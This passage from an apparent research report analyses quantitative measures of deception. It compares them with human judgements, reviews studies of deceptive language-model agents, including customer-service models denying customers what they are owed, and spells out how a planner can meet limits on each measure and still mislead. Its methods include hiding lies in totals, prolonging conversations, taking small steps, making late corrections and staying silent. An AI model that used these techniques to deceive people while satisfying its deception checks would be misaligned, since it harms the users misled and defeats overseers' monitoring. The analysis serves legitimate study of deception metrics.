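A planner that forecasts beliefs can make the same mistake about depth as these receivers, and how much the error matters depends on the measure. In the dialogue measure that Abdulhai and colleagues use, listeners update their beliefs using their own model of the speaker, so the same conversation can score differently for different listeners.

Suppose the planner's estimate of how likely the observer thinks a message is in each state can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The log-odds shift against one rival can then be wrong by as much as ln 4, or 1.386 nats, whatever the prior. The change in log loss can be wrong by the same amount, but by much less if the observer remains almost certain of the truth. The true state's probability and the false mass over exclusive states can each be wrong by at most 1/3. On a list of overlapping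 propositions, the errors can add up. An error about the observer's prior doesn't affect the log-odds shift, but it changes the other measures.

To compute divergence from the truthful-policy posterior, the planner must forecast what the observer would believe after the message sent and after the message an honest agent would have sent. If the planner wrongly thinks that the observer would rule out a state after one message but not the other, it can compute an infinite divergence when the true one is finite. If it misjudges whether the observer is trusting or suspicious, the message has the opposite effect from the one forecast, and the planner cannot detect this from a positive divergence.

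Such a mistake can also change which message looks honest. For the suspicious observer in the table, the true statement "cup 2" raises log loss by 1.204 nats, and a false one lowers it by 0.300. A planner that only minimises expected log loss will therefore choose lying over silence if it assigns a probability of less than about 14% to the observer being credulous. If the observer is credulous, the lie raises their log loss by 1.897 nats.

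## Comparison with human judgments of deception

A lie can leave a suspicious observer better informed, yet few people would say that the liar behaved honestly. People usually judge deception by what the speaker knew and intended, as well as by what the observer ended up believing. The four measures score only beliefs, so their results sometimes differ from ordinary judgement, though the difference is not always an error in the measure.

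### Six cases at a railway station

Suppose a train leaves from platform 2. Platform 1 is next to the entrance, and platforms 2 and 3 share an island on the far side of the tracks.

- Discounted lie: a stranger says "platform 1" to a wary traveller, who thinks strangers name the right platform 40% of the time and each wrong one 30% of the time.
- Selective truth: a guard knows that the departure board is out of date, but tells a traveller only that the board shows platform 1, which is true. The traveller thinks the board is right 80% of the time.
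- Silence: a guard realises that a traveller is 90% sure of platform 1 and says nothing.
- Confusion: a traveller is rightly 90% sure of platform 2, until a guard gives such a tangled account of recent changes that the traveller has no idea.
- Corrective lie: a prankster says "platform 3" to a traveller who is 90% sure of platform 1. The traveller knows that people mix up platforms 2 and 3, so both become more likely.
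- Honest error: a passenger who has seen only the board tells a traveller that it shows platform 1.

The table lists beliefs about platforms 1, 2 and 3 in that order. False mass adds the belief in two falsehoods, "the train does not leave from platform 2" and "the train does not leave from the island", so belief in platform 1 counts twice. The log-odds shift is toward the worst rival. For the divergence, D(t‖q), the truthful policy is to tell the traveller everything the speaker knows about the platform. The travellers who meet guards think a guard who names a platform is right 98% of the time.

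| Case | Belief before | Belief after | Belief after an honest answer | Probability lost by the truth | Rise in false mass | Log-odds shift | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted lie | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) | 0.033 | 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| Selective truth | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.233 | 0.70 | 2.079 | 2.170 |
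| Silence | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.15, 0.84, 0.01) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.074 |
| Confusion | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.0006, 0.9989, 0.0006) | 0.567 | 0.85 | 2.890 | 1.089 |
| Corrective lie | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.30, 0.25, 0.45) | (0.30, 0.45, 0.25) | −0.200 | −0.80 | 0.588 | 0.118 |
| Honest error | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.233 | 0.70 | 2.079 | 0 |

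In the selective truth and the honest error, the speakers use the same words and produce the same belief, so every measure that starts from the prior gives them the same score. Most people would say that only the guard deceived anyone. Recent tests of AI agents make the same distinction. *DecepEval* (2026) counts a misleading answer as deception only if the agent had received the true information, and *AgentDecept* (2026) excuses an agent that relied on a corrupted tool result it had no reason to doubt. The divergence also gives the two speakers different scores. For deciding whom to blame, the human judgement should take precedence over the other three measures. Those three are right for deciding who needs correcting, because both travellers are equally wrong. None of the four measures establishes intent, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception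 Detector for AIs*, consider hard to establish for current language models.

Silence scores zero on every measure that uses the observer's prior belief as its baseline. People judge silence by its circumstances. A guard who stays silent when the traveller asks for help seems deceptive, but a passer-by who minds their own business does not. *AgentDecept* counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the missing fact, the fact matters, and the response leaves the user with a false understanding. This rule is sensible and should take precedence over the zero score from prior-based measures. A measure can adopt it by using a truthful policy that discloses such facts as its baseline.

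Confusion gets the highest log-odds score of the six, although the traveller ends up believing nothing false. The high score is reasonable because the guard did a lot of damage: the traveller knew the platform and now doesn't. But you can't tell from the score alone whether the traveller is unsure of the platform or confident in the wrong one, and many people would call only the second deceived.

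The corrective lie improves the traveller's belief according to two of the measures. It also sends them to the right island, where they can probably still catch the train. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in their dialogue study, in which a seller falsely says that a small house is big and the buyer rightly infers that it has many bedrooms. People still object to such lies, presumably because they compare them with the truth rather than with saying nothing. An honest answer would have left the traveller with a probability of 0.45 for platform 2, instead of 0.25. The truth is the better baseline here, although the prankster did leave the traveller better off than silence would have.

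The discounted lie scores low on every measure because it barely changed the wary traveller's belief. A trusting traveller would have become 98% sure of platform 1. *DecepEval* counts a false answer as deceptive if it could mislead the recipient, even if the recipient doesn't act on it. The low score is correct as a measure of what happened to the wary traveller, and for that purpose it should override the human judgement. A rule for speakers should instead score the lie by its effect on someone who trusts it, because otherwise speakers could excuse a lie by pointing out that nobody believes them.

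### Misleading with accurate research

*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes a form of selective truth in which companies fund and publicise sound research to draw attention away from their own products. Coca-Cola promoted research on exercise and obesity, which made sugary drinks seem a less important cause of obesity. The tobacco industry publicised other causes of lung disease, including asbestos, air pollution and early marriage. The sugar industry funded research on fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease.

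O'Connor and Freeborn show that a true report can mislead people who reason perfectly. In their model, an effect has two independent possible causes. Sneezing, for example, can come from a cold or a high pollen count. Suppose each cause has a prior probability of 0.5, and the probability of sneezing is 0.1 with neither cause, 0.8 with one and 0.9 with both. Someone who starts sneezing should then be 65% sure that they have a cold. If they learn that the pollen count is high, this should fall to 53%, because pollen may explain the sneezing. If they do have a cold, the true report about pollen has raised their log loss on that question by 0.211 nats.

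A rational observer who knows the speaker's policy still becomes more accurate on average across all the reports the speaker might have made. But a company that knows what its research has found can choose to speak when the truth helps it. The result also depends on which question is scored. If the score covers all four combinations of cold and pollen, the report lowers log loss by 0.425 nats, because the person does have both. People who call Coca-Cola's campaign misleading are thinking about whether sugary drinks cause obesity, so a measure should score beliefs on that question.

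### Which measure best predicts people's ratings?

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) cites meta-analyses in which laypeople distinguished true statements from deceptive ones no better than chance, so their guesses about who is lying would be a poor test of any measure. It is more useful to ask them how deceptive a conversation seems and compare their answers with how far the listener's belief moved.

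Abdulhai and colleagues made this comparison for conversations between language models. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(1/n) [Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ(n)| − Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ(0)|],

where n is the number of turns the speaker takes, φᵢ is 1 if feature i is true and 0 if it is false, and bᵢ(t) is the listener's belief in that feature after the speaker's turn t. The measure also equals the average change in error per turn, because the intermediate beliefs cancel out. A lie that the speaker corrects before the end therefore adds nothing, though someone who read the whole conversation might well hold it against the speaker.

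In the four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, a charity worker asks for a donation of up to $2, and two agents bargain over books, hats and balls without knowing how much the other values each item. The first three tasks each involve five facts, such as whether the house has a basement or whether the charity has already helped 100 children.

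The formal model assumes a naive listener, who trusts the speaker and doesn't change their mind about features the speaker leaves out. But to compute the scores, Abdulhai and colleagues asked a language model to read the conversation and estimate what the listener believed. In their worked examples, each estimate is either 0 or 1, so the score doesn't change when a listener becomes a little less sure of a feature.

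Twenty people rated 60 conversations, 15 from each task, for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Belief change in either direction | 0.738 |
| Share of turns a language model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of turns a language model judges false | 0.609 |
| A language model's 1-to-5 rating of each turn | 0.584 |

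The measures based on the listener's beliefs predicted human ratings better than those based on single turns. But if the 60 conversations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and from about 0.60 to 0.84 for undirected belief change. These intervals overlap so much that the study provides little evidence that including the direction of the change helps to predict ratings. That is surprising, because undirected change cannot distinguish a lie from a correction. Perhaps most of the large changes in these conversations were in the wrong direction. In a test set with more honest corrections, undirected change should do much worse.

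In an earlier study, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) used a larger sample and found weaker correlations. Fifty people each rated ten conversations in each of three settings, which gave 1,500 ratings. The researchers computed two kinds of regret, one for worse beliefs and one for worse outcomes in the listener's task, and combined them by regression.

| Setting | Beliefs | Task outcome | Combined | GPT-4's ratings |
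|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Outside the house sale, even the belief score, with a correlation of 0.37, explained only about 14% of the variance in people's ratings. The researchers suggest that the ratings may have been noisy because it was unclear how the listener would interpret the speaker. People may also have been judging something else, such as the speaker's motives. A nutritionist who exaggerates for a patient's benefit may seem less deceptive than a seller who exaggerates for money.

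### Estimating the listener's beliefs

The examples in the 2025 study raise doubts about the language model's estimates. In one, a charity worker avoids mentioning the charity's weaknesses. No single statement counts as deceptive, but belief misalignment is 0.25, and Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the measure detected the omission. However, the donor wrongly believed both before and after the conversation that the charity had a dedicated team and had already helped 100 children. These errors cancel out, as in the case of the silent guard.

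The 0.25 instead comes from the last estimate of the donor's beliefs. In that estimate, the donor suddenly stops believing in a planned community kitchen, which the worker has been describing throughout, and starts to believe that the charity has high administrative costs. A flattering account of the charity would be unlikely to produce either change.

In another example, a nutritionist gives an evasive answer about whether cutting out carbohydrates boosts energy, and the patient ends up with the wrong belief. The researchers attribute this to the evasive answer. But the estimated belief had already changed three replies earlier, when the nutritionist had discussed only protein. That estimate exactly matches the preferences the patient had listed, so the language model may have confused what the patient wanted with what they believed.

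It also seems odd that, in the house task, five of the eight models scored as more deceptive when told to be honest than when told to lie. The 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama model scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the models overcorrected, for example by adding too many caveats. Errors in the belief estimates could also explain the result, and human ratings of those conversations would help distinguish the two explanations.

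### Does a score of 0.41 mean the listener was misled?

Across models and tasks, the average score without any instruction to deceive was 0.41. Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a positive score does not necessarily mean movement away from the truth. They report in their appendix that raw scores in the house task ranged from about −1 to 0.5, but they do not give the exact rescaling method.

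If the scores were rescaled by the common method of mapping the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1, a raw score of zero, meaning no change in belief, becomes 0.67. The average of 0.42 in the house task then corresponds to a raw score of about −0.37, so the typical seller moved the buyer toward the truth. If the range was instead symmetrical around zero, no change becomes 0.5, and 0.42 is still movement toward the truth. It would be movement away from the truth only under some other method, such as setting all negative scores to zero.

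Some evidence counts against the first two readings. If undirected change and misalignment both correlate with the same ratings as strongly as the study reports, they must also correlate with each other, at 0.17 or higher. Larger changes in belief therefore tended to go with greater misalignment, which would be odd if most speakers were informing their listeners. However, the 60 rated conversations may not have been typical.

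An extra example, about a customer choosing a laptop, adds to the uncertainty. The support agent never says anything clearly false but leaves the customer wrong about three of five features, and the reported score is 0.6. The agent speaks seven times, so the formula cannot give a raw score above 3/7, or 0.43. The 0.6 is the share of features the customer got wrong at the end, regardless of what they believed at the start.

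The scaling also affects comparisons between models. Abdulhai and colleagues report that instruction tuning made the 70-billion-parameter Llama model 235% more deceptive in the house task, because its score rose from 0.20 to 0.67. If 0.67 means no change, buyers' beliefs were about as accurate after talking to the tuned model as before, while the untuned model made them considerably more accurate. The tuned model still did worse, but "235% more deceptive" is misleading. The study's headline figure of deception in 26% of turns does not have this problem, because it matches the average share of turns that the language model judged deceptive.

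### Training a model to mislead less

Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a penalty in training. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 9,700 pairs of house-sale dialogues and tested it on another 2,400.

| Model | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
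| Reinforcement learning (PPO) to reduce misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the score by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. A lower score is better on any of the linear scales, but the percentage means little unless a score of zero represents no deception. If a score of 0.67 represents no change in belief, the raw score fell from −0.27 to −0.84, so the trained seller informed buyers about three times as much per turn.

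Task reward fell by a quarter, although the researchers say that the improvement came without a significant loss in task performance. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues roughly halved the misalignment score with almost no loss of task reward. The researchers tested the trained model with the measure they had trained it on rather than with new human ratings, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the measure. The result shows that training can lower the score, but not that people would find the trained seller less deceptive.

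### Scoring error and confusion separately

Ornik and Topcu's robbers succeed if the police pick the wrong bank, whether the police are sure of it or just guessing. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, separate these possibilities. In their experiment, people watched a simulated robot move toward one of two targets and used a slider to show which one they expected it to reach. The slider position μ(t) ran from 0 for the left target to 1 for the right. If T is the true target and τ the length of the round, then

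error = (1/τ) ∫ |T − μ(t)| dt

confusion = (1/τ) ∫ t |μ′(t)| dt.

If the slider position is the probability of the right-hand target, error is the false mass averaged over time. Confusion is the total amount the person changed their mind, with later changes given more weight. Someone who goes straight to the wrong target and stays there has a high error and no confusion, while someone who keeps switching has an error of about 0.5 and high confusion.

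The robot could exaggerate toward the wrong target, switch back and forth, stay midway between the targets, or go straight to the right one. Thirty participants played 20 rounds with a robot that chose among these routes at random, and another thirty played with one that avoided routes it had used often. With the second robot, participants' average error stayed between 0.47 and 0.57 and was significantly above 0.5 only in the first round. After that, people did about as well as if they had left the slider in the middle. The robot mostly kept them from knowing its target rather than convincing them of the wrong one. Even the straight route could fool people who had learned to expect tricks.

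Those participants rated the robot 4.8 out of 7 for deception on average. Ayub and colleagues compare this with 3.5, although the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The average ratings for trust and entertainment were 2.2 and 6.1. People were thus willing to call a robot deceptive when it had mainly left them uncertain, contrary to the philosophers who say deception requires a false belief. The robot was hiding its target in a guessing game, so the ratings may not reflect how people judge a confusing guard at a station. Because people rated the robot only once, at the end, the study can't show whether error or confusion influenced their ratings more.

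*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) reports a study in which 240 people gave their best guess at an agent's goal, their confidence in that guess, and a second guess. The second guess shows whether someone whose first guess was wrong still considered the true goal likely. The study's planner was significantly more deceptive than one other planner on all three measures, but it did not differ significantly from another in how often people's first guesses were wrong or how confident they were in those wrong guesses, a pattern that a single deception score would have hidden.

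### Partial lies

A speaker can also mislead by asserting something they think is probably, but not certainly, false. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, in *Lying, more or less*, call this a partial lie. Their example is a weather forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain but says it will rain, because he wants the golf course to himself.

In a simulated game, a magician picks one of eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A player tries to identify the coin from 500 tosses. Before each toss the magician predicts the result, and in the simplest version he always names the less likely side. The player's trust in him is (c + 1)/(k + 2), where c is the number of correct predictions and k is the number made so far.

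The outright lie, about a coin that always lands heads, did little lasting damage because the magician was always wrong and the player soon learned to believe the opposite. Lies about a fair coin were also nearly harmless, because the magician was right half the time and the player ignored him. Lies did the most damage, measured by the Brier score, when the coin landed on one side about 70% or 80% of the time. Across all coins and rates of lying, 19% of the players who faced this kind of lying never gave the true coin a probability of at least 0.5, while every player who ignored the magician did so at some point.

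For example, with the 80% coin, the magician always says "tails" and is right one time in five, so the player's trust settles near 0.2. The player then expects to hear "tails" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 if the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and 0.74 if it lands heads 90%. Each prediction therefore shifts the log-odds by 0.085 nats toward the 90% coin. Each toss shifts them back by only 0.044 nats on average, so the player ends up sure of the wrong coin.

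Much of the harm thus comes from how the player learns. The magician says "tails" every time, so after a while another "tails" gives no new information about the coin, but the player still treats it as new evidence. An observer who understood the magician's policy would not make this mistake.

Trpin and colleagues suggest that habitual partial liars may deserve more blame than outright liars because they are harder to see through. However, a magician who always names the more likely side does almost exactly as much damage as a partial liar. His trust score settles near 0.8, and the player learns as much from his "heads" as from the liar's "tails". People would presumably call one magician a liar and the other a reasonable forecaster. A measure of belief gives them the same score because the player's error is the same, but it leaves out the difference in intent, which matters for blame.

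The philosopher Krauss proposed a condition on lying that is closer to the measures. As Trpin and colleagues explain it, a speaker meets the condition if they expect a trusting listener to end up with a less appropriate degree of belief. Suppose a forecaster who is 51% sure of rain tells a listener that it will rain, raising the listener's probability of rain from 50% to 80%. By the forecaster's estimate, the listener's expected log loss rises from 0.693 to 0.902.

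Another philosopher, Benton, objects with a case where two friends are both 80% sure of something and one tells the other that it is true. If this makes the other 90% sure, the speaker should expect the other's log loss to rise from 0.500 to 0.545, even though the speaker was only trying to tell the truth. Benton also describes a speaker who clearly lies by repeating a falsehood to someone already certain of it, but leaves the listener no worse off. In both cases, human judgement rather than the measure should determine whether the speaker lied. The measure does correctly show that agreement made the friend slightly overconfident, which a speaker could avoid by saying "probably".

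The simulation does not test how people judge such lies, and it assumes that the player finds out at once whether each prediction was right, which is seldom possible with real lies. Medium lies remained the most damaging when Trpin and colleagues started the player off trusting the magician by default, but the effect largely disappeared if the magician lied only some of the time.

### Accusations in Werewolf

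The effect of trust on belief change is easier to see in the party game Werewolf, because the experimenter knows every player's role. A few players are secretly wolves, and the villagers try to identify them. For *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models play 200 games and collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They asked 40 open-weight models to take the place of a villager and report how each message changed their suspicion of both players, on a scale from −3 (more likely a villager) to +3 (more likely a wolf).

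| Accuser's real team | Average shift for the accused | Average shift for the accuser |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | +0.98 | −0.51 |
| Wolf | +0.74 | −0.34 |

These figures are for direct accusations. The shift in suspicion of the accused doesn't show whether the models were misled, because wolves sometimes accuse other wolves. The shift for the accuser is easier to interpret. Wolves become less suspected on average after making an accusation, and lower suspicion of a wolf is always a move toward falsehood. A measure of belief change that ignores roles would not distinguish this from lower suspicion of a villager who makes an accusation, which is a move toward the truth.

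When the models already trusted the accuser, they became about equally suspicious of the accused whether the accuser was a villager (0.94) or a wolf (0.96). When models with at least 30 billion parameters already suspected a wolf, its accusation made them slightly less suspicious of the accused (−0.12) and more suspicious of the wolf (+0.47). In the same situation, the smallest models became more suspicious of the accused (+0.30) and less suspicious of the wolf (−0.56).

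No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether human observers would respond the same way or which accusations they would call deceptive. Yang and colleagues also showed each model its earlier belief and asked it to report the change directly, which may have anchored its answer. Someone who read the transcript and knew the roles would probably call a wolf's accusation of a villager deceptive whether or not anyone believed it.

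## How a planner can satisfy each measure and still mislead

A planner searches for the messages that earn the most reward. If some high-reward messages mislead the observer but barely change the measure, the planner will tend to find them. How easily it finds them depends on how the designer builds the measure into the planning problem.

Let R be the planner's reward, and let dₜ be the amount by which message t raises the chosen measure, according to the observer model. With n messages and a limit c, the problem is to find the policy that maximises E[R] while meeting one of these conditions:

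| Type of limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Per message | dₜ ≤ c for every t |
| Running total | d₁ + … + dₜ ≤ c for every t |
| At the end | d₁ + … + dₙ ≤ c |
| On average | E[d₁ + … + dₙ] ≤ c |

The first three can apply to every message the policy might send, which makes them worst-case limits. *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi, 2020) compares limits on the average with limits on every message. In one example, an advertising platform tells advertisers about a web user, and a limit on the KL divergence between the advertisers' prior and posterior protects the user's privacy. An average limit protects groups of users but lets the platform occasionally reveal a great deal about one person, which a limit on every message prevents. The paper also proves that, for a fixed number of convex limits and a wide family of goals, limiting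 every message instead of the average reduces the sender's best result by at most a constant factor.

Limits on average misleading have the same gap. Suppose an assistant may raise its customers' log loss by an average of 0.05 nats. It can leave 97 customers' beliefs alone and lie to three others, lowering the probability each gives the truth from 50% to 10%. The average rise is then 0.048 nats, which is within the limit. If the observer model assumes a rational observer who knows the policy, the limit rules out nothing, because that observer's log loss never rises on average.

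### A limit or a price

A designer can instead charge the planner for misleading, so that it maximises

E[R − α(d₁ + … + dₙ)],

where α is the price of one unit of the measure. A lie that takes a buyer from 50% to 10% on the truth raises log loss by 1.609 nats. At a price of £1,000 per nat, a seller will tell it whenever it adds more than £1,609 to the profit. A limit of 1 nat forbids this lie at any profit, but it allows a lie of 0.9 nats that earns a penny.

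Eilat and Neeman (2023) study a penalty of this kind in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*. The sender's payoff falls by α times the distance between the belief a message induces and the belief that the sender's own strategy should have induced in that state. Their opening example can be recast with a seller and an investor. A project is good with probability 1/3. The investor buys if the probability that it is good is at least 1/2, and the seller, who knows whether it is good, earns 1 from any sale. Distance is the difference between the two beliefs in the probability that the project is good.

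If deception is free, the investor ignores the seller and never buys. At α = 1, the seller can be honest and the investor can believe it, because calling a bad project good would earn 1 and cost 1. Higher prices allow something else:

| Price α | Bad projects the seller calls good | Investor's belief after "good" | Seller's average payoff | Investor's wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1/3 | None |
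| 1.5 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 or more | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

These are equilibria that give the seller the highest possible payoff at each penalty level. A higher penalty for deception makes the seller mislead more often, and at α = 2 the investor makes as many wrong decisions as with no seller. The seller never incurs the penalty, because the strategy that sets the standard for deception already includes calling some bad projects good. The penalty only stops the seller from calling even more of them good, which is why the investor continues to listen. Yet at α = 2, each bad project that the seller calls good raises the investor's log loss by 0.288 nats.

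The result depends on the standard. If the seller instead paid for the distance between the investor's belief and the actual state, calling a bad project good under the last strategy would cost the seller α/2, so any price above 2 would make it unprofitable.

A higher penalty for deception, α, does help the receiver in Eilat and Neeman's other main model, where the two sides' interests partly agree. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver's action to be higher than the state by a fixed amount b. The penalty in effect reduces this bias to b − α/2. If b is 0.1, the sender does best by telling the receiver which of two intervals contains the state when α is 0, and which of three when α is 0.1. Once α reaches 0.2, the sender can reveal the state exactly.

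### Hiding a lie in a total

Suppose a buyer gives probability 0.5 to the truth about each of five features of a house. The seller tells the truth about four of them, raising these probabilities to 0.95, and lies about the fifth, lowering it to 0.05. The buyer's total error falls from 2.5 to

4 × 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.15,

so false mass over the five features records a large improvement and the lie disappears. Each truth lowers the total by 0.45, enough to pay for one lie.

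Log loss over the 32 combinations of features has the same weakness, though more truths are needed to offset a lie. If the features are independent, the loss falls from 3.47 to 3.20 nats despite the lie. A lie raises it by 2.30 nats and a truth lowers it by only 0.64, so the seller needs four truths per lie. The log-odds shift reveals the lie if one compares the true combination with the one that differs only in the fifth feature, because the log-odds move 2.94 nats against the truth. Divergence from a policy of stating all five features truthfully also reveals it, at 2.65 nats.

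Scoring each feature separately and limiting each score fixes this, but some honest statements then break the rule. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, which leads the buyer to wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. Under separate limits, the seller must either leave out the bathrooms or also say how many bedrooms there are. Giving both facts is usually better for the buyer, but a planner can do this only if its model of the observer includes the inference from bathrooms to bedrooms.

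Dividing by the number of utterances, as belief misalignment does, creates another loophole. Two lies that raise the buyer's total error by 0.9 score 0.30 in a conversation of three utterances and 0.09 in one of ten. A seller with a limit of 0.1 can therefore tell both lies and stay under the limit by prolonging the conversation. The division also wrongly encourages a seller who informs the buyer to keep the conversation short, because the same improvement then earns more credit. Any measure that averages over messages has this problem, and using the total removes it. However, a fixed limit on the total is stricter for long conversations, because small errors in the forecast beliefs can add up over more utterances.

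A planner can also shift false probability onto the option that benefits it most. Suppose a travel site knows which of four hotels suits a traveller best, but earns a commission from another. The traveller starts with a probability of 1/4 for each. The site persuades the traveller to rule out the two hotels that are neither best nor pay a commission, and to favour the one that pays. The belief becomes (1/4, 3/4, 0, 0), with the best hotel listed first and the one that pays second. Log loss and false mass over the four hotels are unchanged because the best hotel still has probability 1/4. The site cannot raise the probability of the hotel that pays above 3/4 without raising log loss.

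The Brier score worsens from 0.75 to 1.125, and the log-odds shift by 1.099 nats toward the paying hotel. Limiting either would stop the site. But the Brier score would also penalise a witness who gives a detective a genuine alibi, and a log-odds limit for every rival would react to changes in far-fetched possibilities. One compromise is to keep the log-loss limit and apply the log-odds limit only to rivals that end with a probability of at least 5%. The log-loss limit catches a planner that spreads the traveller's belief over many falsehoods, each just below that threshold. The compromise still blocks some honest evidence that makes the truth more probable but helps a serious rival more.

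### Small steps and late corrections

A planner can stay within a limit on each message and still mislead by sending many messages. Ten messages that each shift the log-odds against the truth by 0.2 nats all satisfy a limit of 0.25, but together they shift the log-odds by 2 nats and lower the observer's belief in the truth from 50% to 12%. Per-message limits on the other measures fail in the same way. For example, no message in this sequence raises false mass by more than 0.05.

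A limit on the running total stops this, provided that the planner tracks the total for each observer across conversations. If five assistants from one company talk to the same customer and each has its own limit of 0.4 nats, together they can produce the same shift. The limit can also force an honest speaker to stop reporting evidence that happens to point the wrong way, even if later evidence would have corrected the impression.

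A planner can also keep a running total at zero by informing someone and later confusing them. A guard who raises a traveller's confidence in the right platform from 50% to 90%, then confuses the traveller back to 50%, has a total of zero. Counting only the shifts against the truth would penalise some honest reports. Suppose someone who thinks a fair die may land on six a third of the time hears an honest report of sixty rolls. If there are ten sixes, they shift the log-odds against the truth by 6.93 nats, and the other fifty rolls shift them back by 11.16. The report would be penalised heavily, although the listener ends up much closer to the truth. A better measure compares the traveller's belief with what an honest guard would have left them believing, since an honest guard would not have confused them.

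Limits that apply only at the end have a different weakness. Suppose a seller says that a house has a garage when it doesn't, and the buyer's probability for the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The buyer signs. The seller then hands over the floor plan, which raises the probability to 0.95. Belief misalignment over the two utterances is

(0.05 − 0.5)/2 = −0.225,

which counts the seller as informative.

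The robbers in Ornik and Topcu's example benefit from the same delay. At each step, the police keep their current guess with probability 1 − p and otherwise switch to a bank that the robbers have just moved closer to. Suppose p is 0.2 and the police have settled on the wrong bank. If the robbers approach only the real target for their last ten steps, the police will still be wrong 11% of the time when the robbers arrive. If the robbers do this for only the last three steps, the figure rises to 51%. A score taken an hour later would show no false belief, because by then everyone knows which bank the robbers chose.

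The measure therefore has to apply whenever the observer might act, or after every message if the planner doesn't know when that is. This also rules out some harmless delays, such as keeping a birthday party secret or teaching a simplified theory before the correct one. A designer can exempt them by listing the decisions that matter, but the measure then doesn't protect the observer in decisions missing from the list.

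### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a buyer is 90% sure that a bad roof is sound. A seller who says nothing about the roof scores zero on every measure of change from the buyer's prior belief, so capping the rise in the score gives the seller no reason to speak. A penalty of α per nat of added log loss can give the seller a reason if it also rewards reductions. Correcting the buyer raises the probability the buyer assigns to the truth from 0.10 to 0.95, which lowers log loss by 2.25 nats and gives the seller a reward of 2.25α. But unless each question is scored separately, the seller can use that reward to offset the penalty for a lie about the cellar.

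The more direct repair compares the buyer's belief with the one a truthful policy would have produced, and requires that policy to correct important errors the seller knows about. Silence about the roof then scores 2.25 nats. This baseline requires the planner to forecast what the buyer believes about subjects nobody has raised and to decide which errors are important. An overcautious planner may overwhelm the buyer with corrections.

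With this baseline, the score depends on which truthful policy is chosen. If the policy only requires the seller to say that the house "may suit some buyers", the honest belief is the same as the prior, and silence scores zero again. The seller in Eilat and Neeman's example goes further and writes the false statements into the policy. Someone other than the planner should therefore write the policy, and it should set a minimum for what the agent must disclose. For example, it could require the agent to answer every question on a list whenever it knows the answer. That protects the observer but exposes legitimate secrets, such as a negotiator's reserve price, so the list needs exceptions, and the planner can mislead by staying silent on any question that is excepted.

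The score should also use the true state, as the actual extra log loss does, because a limit on the KL divergence can rule out telling the whole truth.

### When the observer model is wrong

All the repairs so far rely on the planner's forecast of what the observer will believe, and small differences between observers can have large effects. In a pilot experiment in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), a persuading agent succeeded 97% of the time in one condition, but 33% against a listener that reasoned more deeply about the persuader.

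*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) varies trust instead. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, the researchers first ask a customer-service model a neutral question to confirm that it knows what a customer is owed, then give it a business reason to deny it. Eleven models that lied fairly often did so in about 38% of cases on average, whether the simulated customer started with low, medium or high trust. But the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% at low trust to 58% at high trust. Success usually meant that the customer missed the lie and didn't get what they were owed. A planner with an observer model based on wary customers would greatly underestimate the harm to trusting ones.

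A belief penalty based on the wrong observer can even encourage exaggeration. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, consider a sender who wants the receiver to have a high estimate of some quantity, such as a company's value. The sender knows a signal s of the true value, but the literally correct report is s + x, where x is an error that comes from the limits of the language or the accounting rules. The sender pays a lying cost of

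(c/2)(report − s − x)²

and a deception cost of

(e/2)(receiver's estimate − sender's own estimate)².

The receiver is rational, expects the sender to exaggerate, and subtracts the expected exaggeration from the report. Raising e therefore encourages the sender to leave out the error x, which the receiver cannot subtract, but doesn't discourage predictable exaggeration. The report becomes more informative, so the receiver responds to it more strongly, and this increases the reward for exaggerating.

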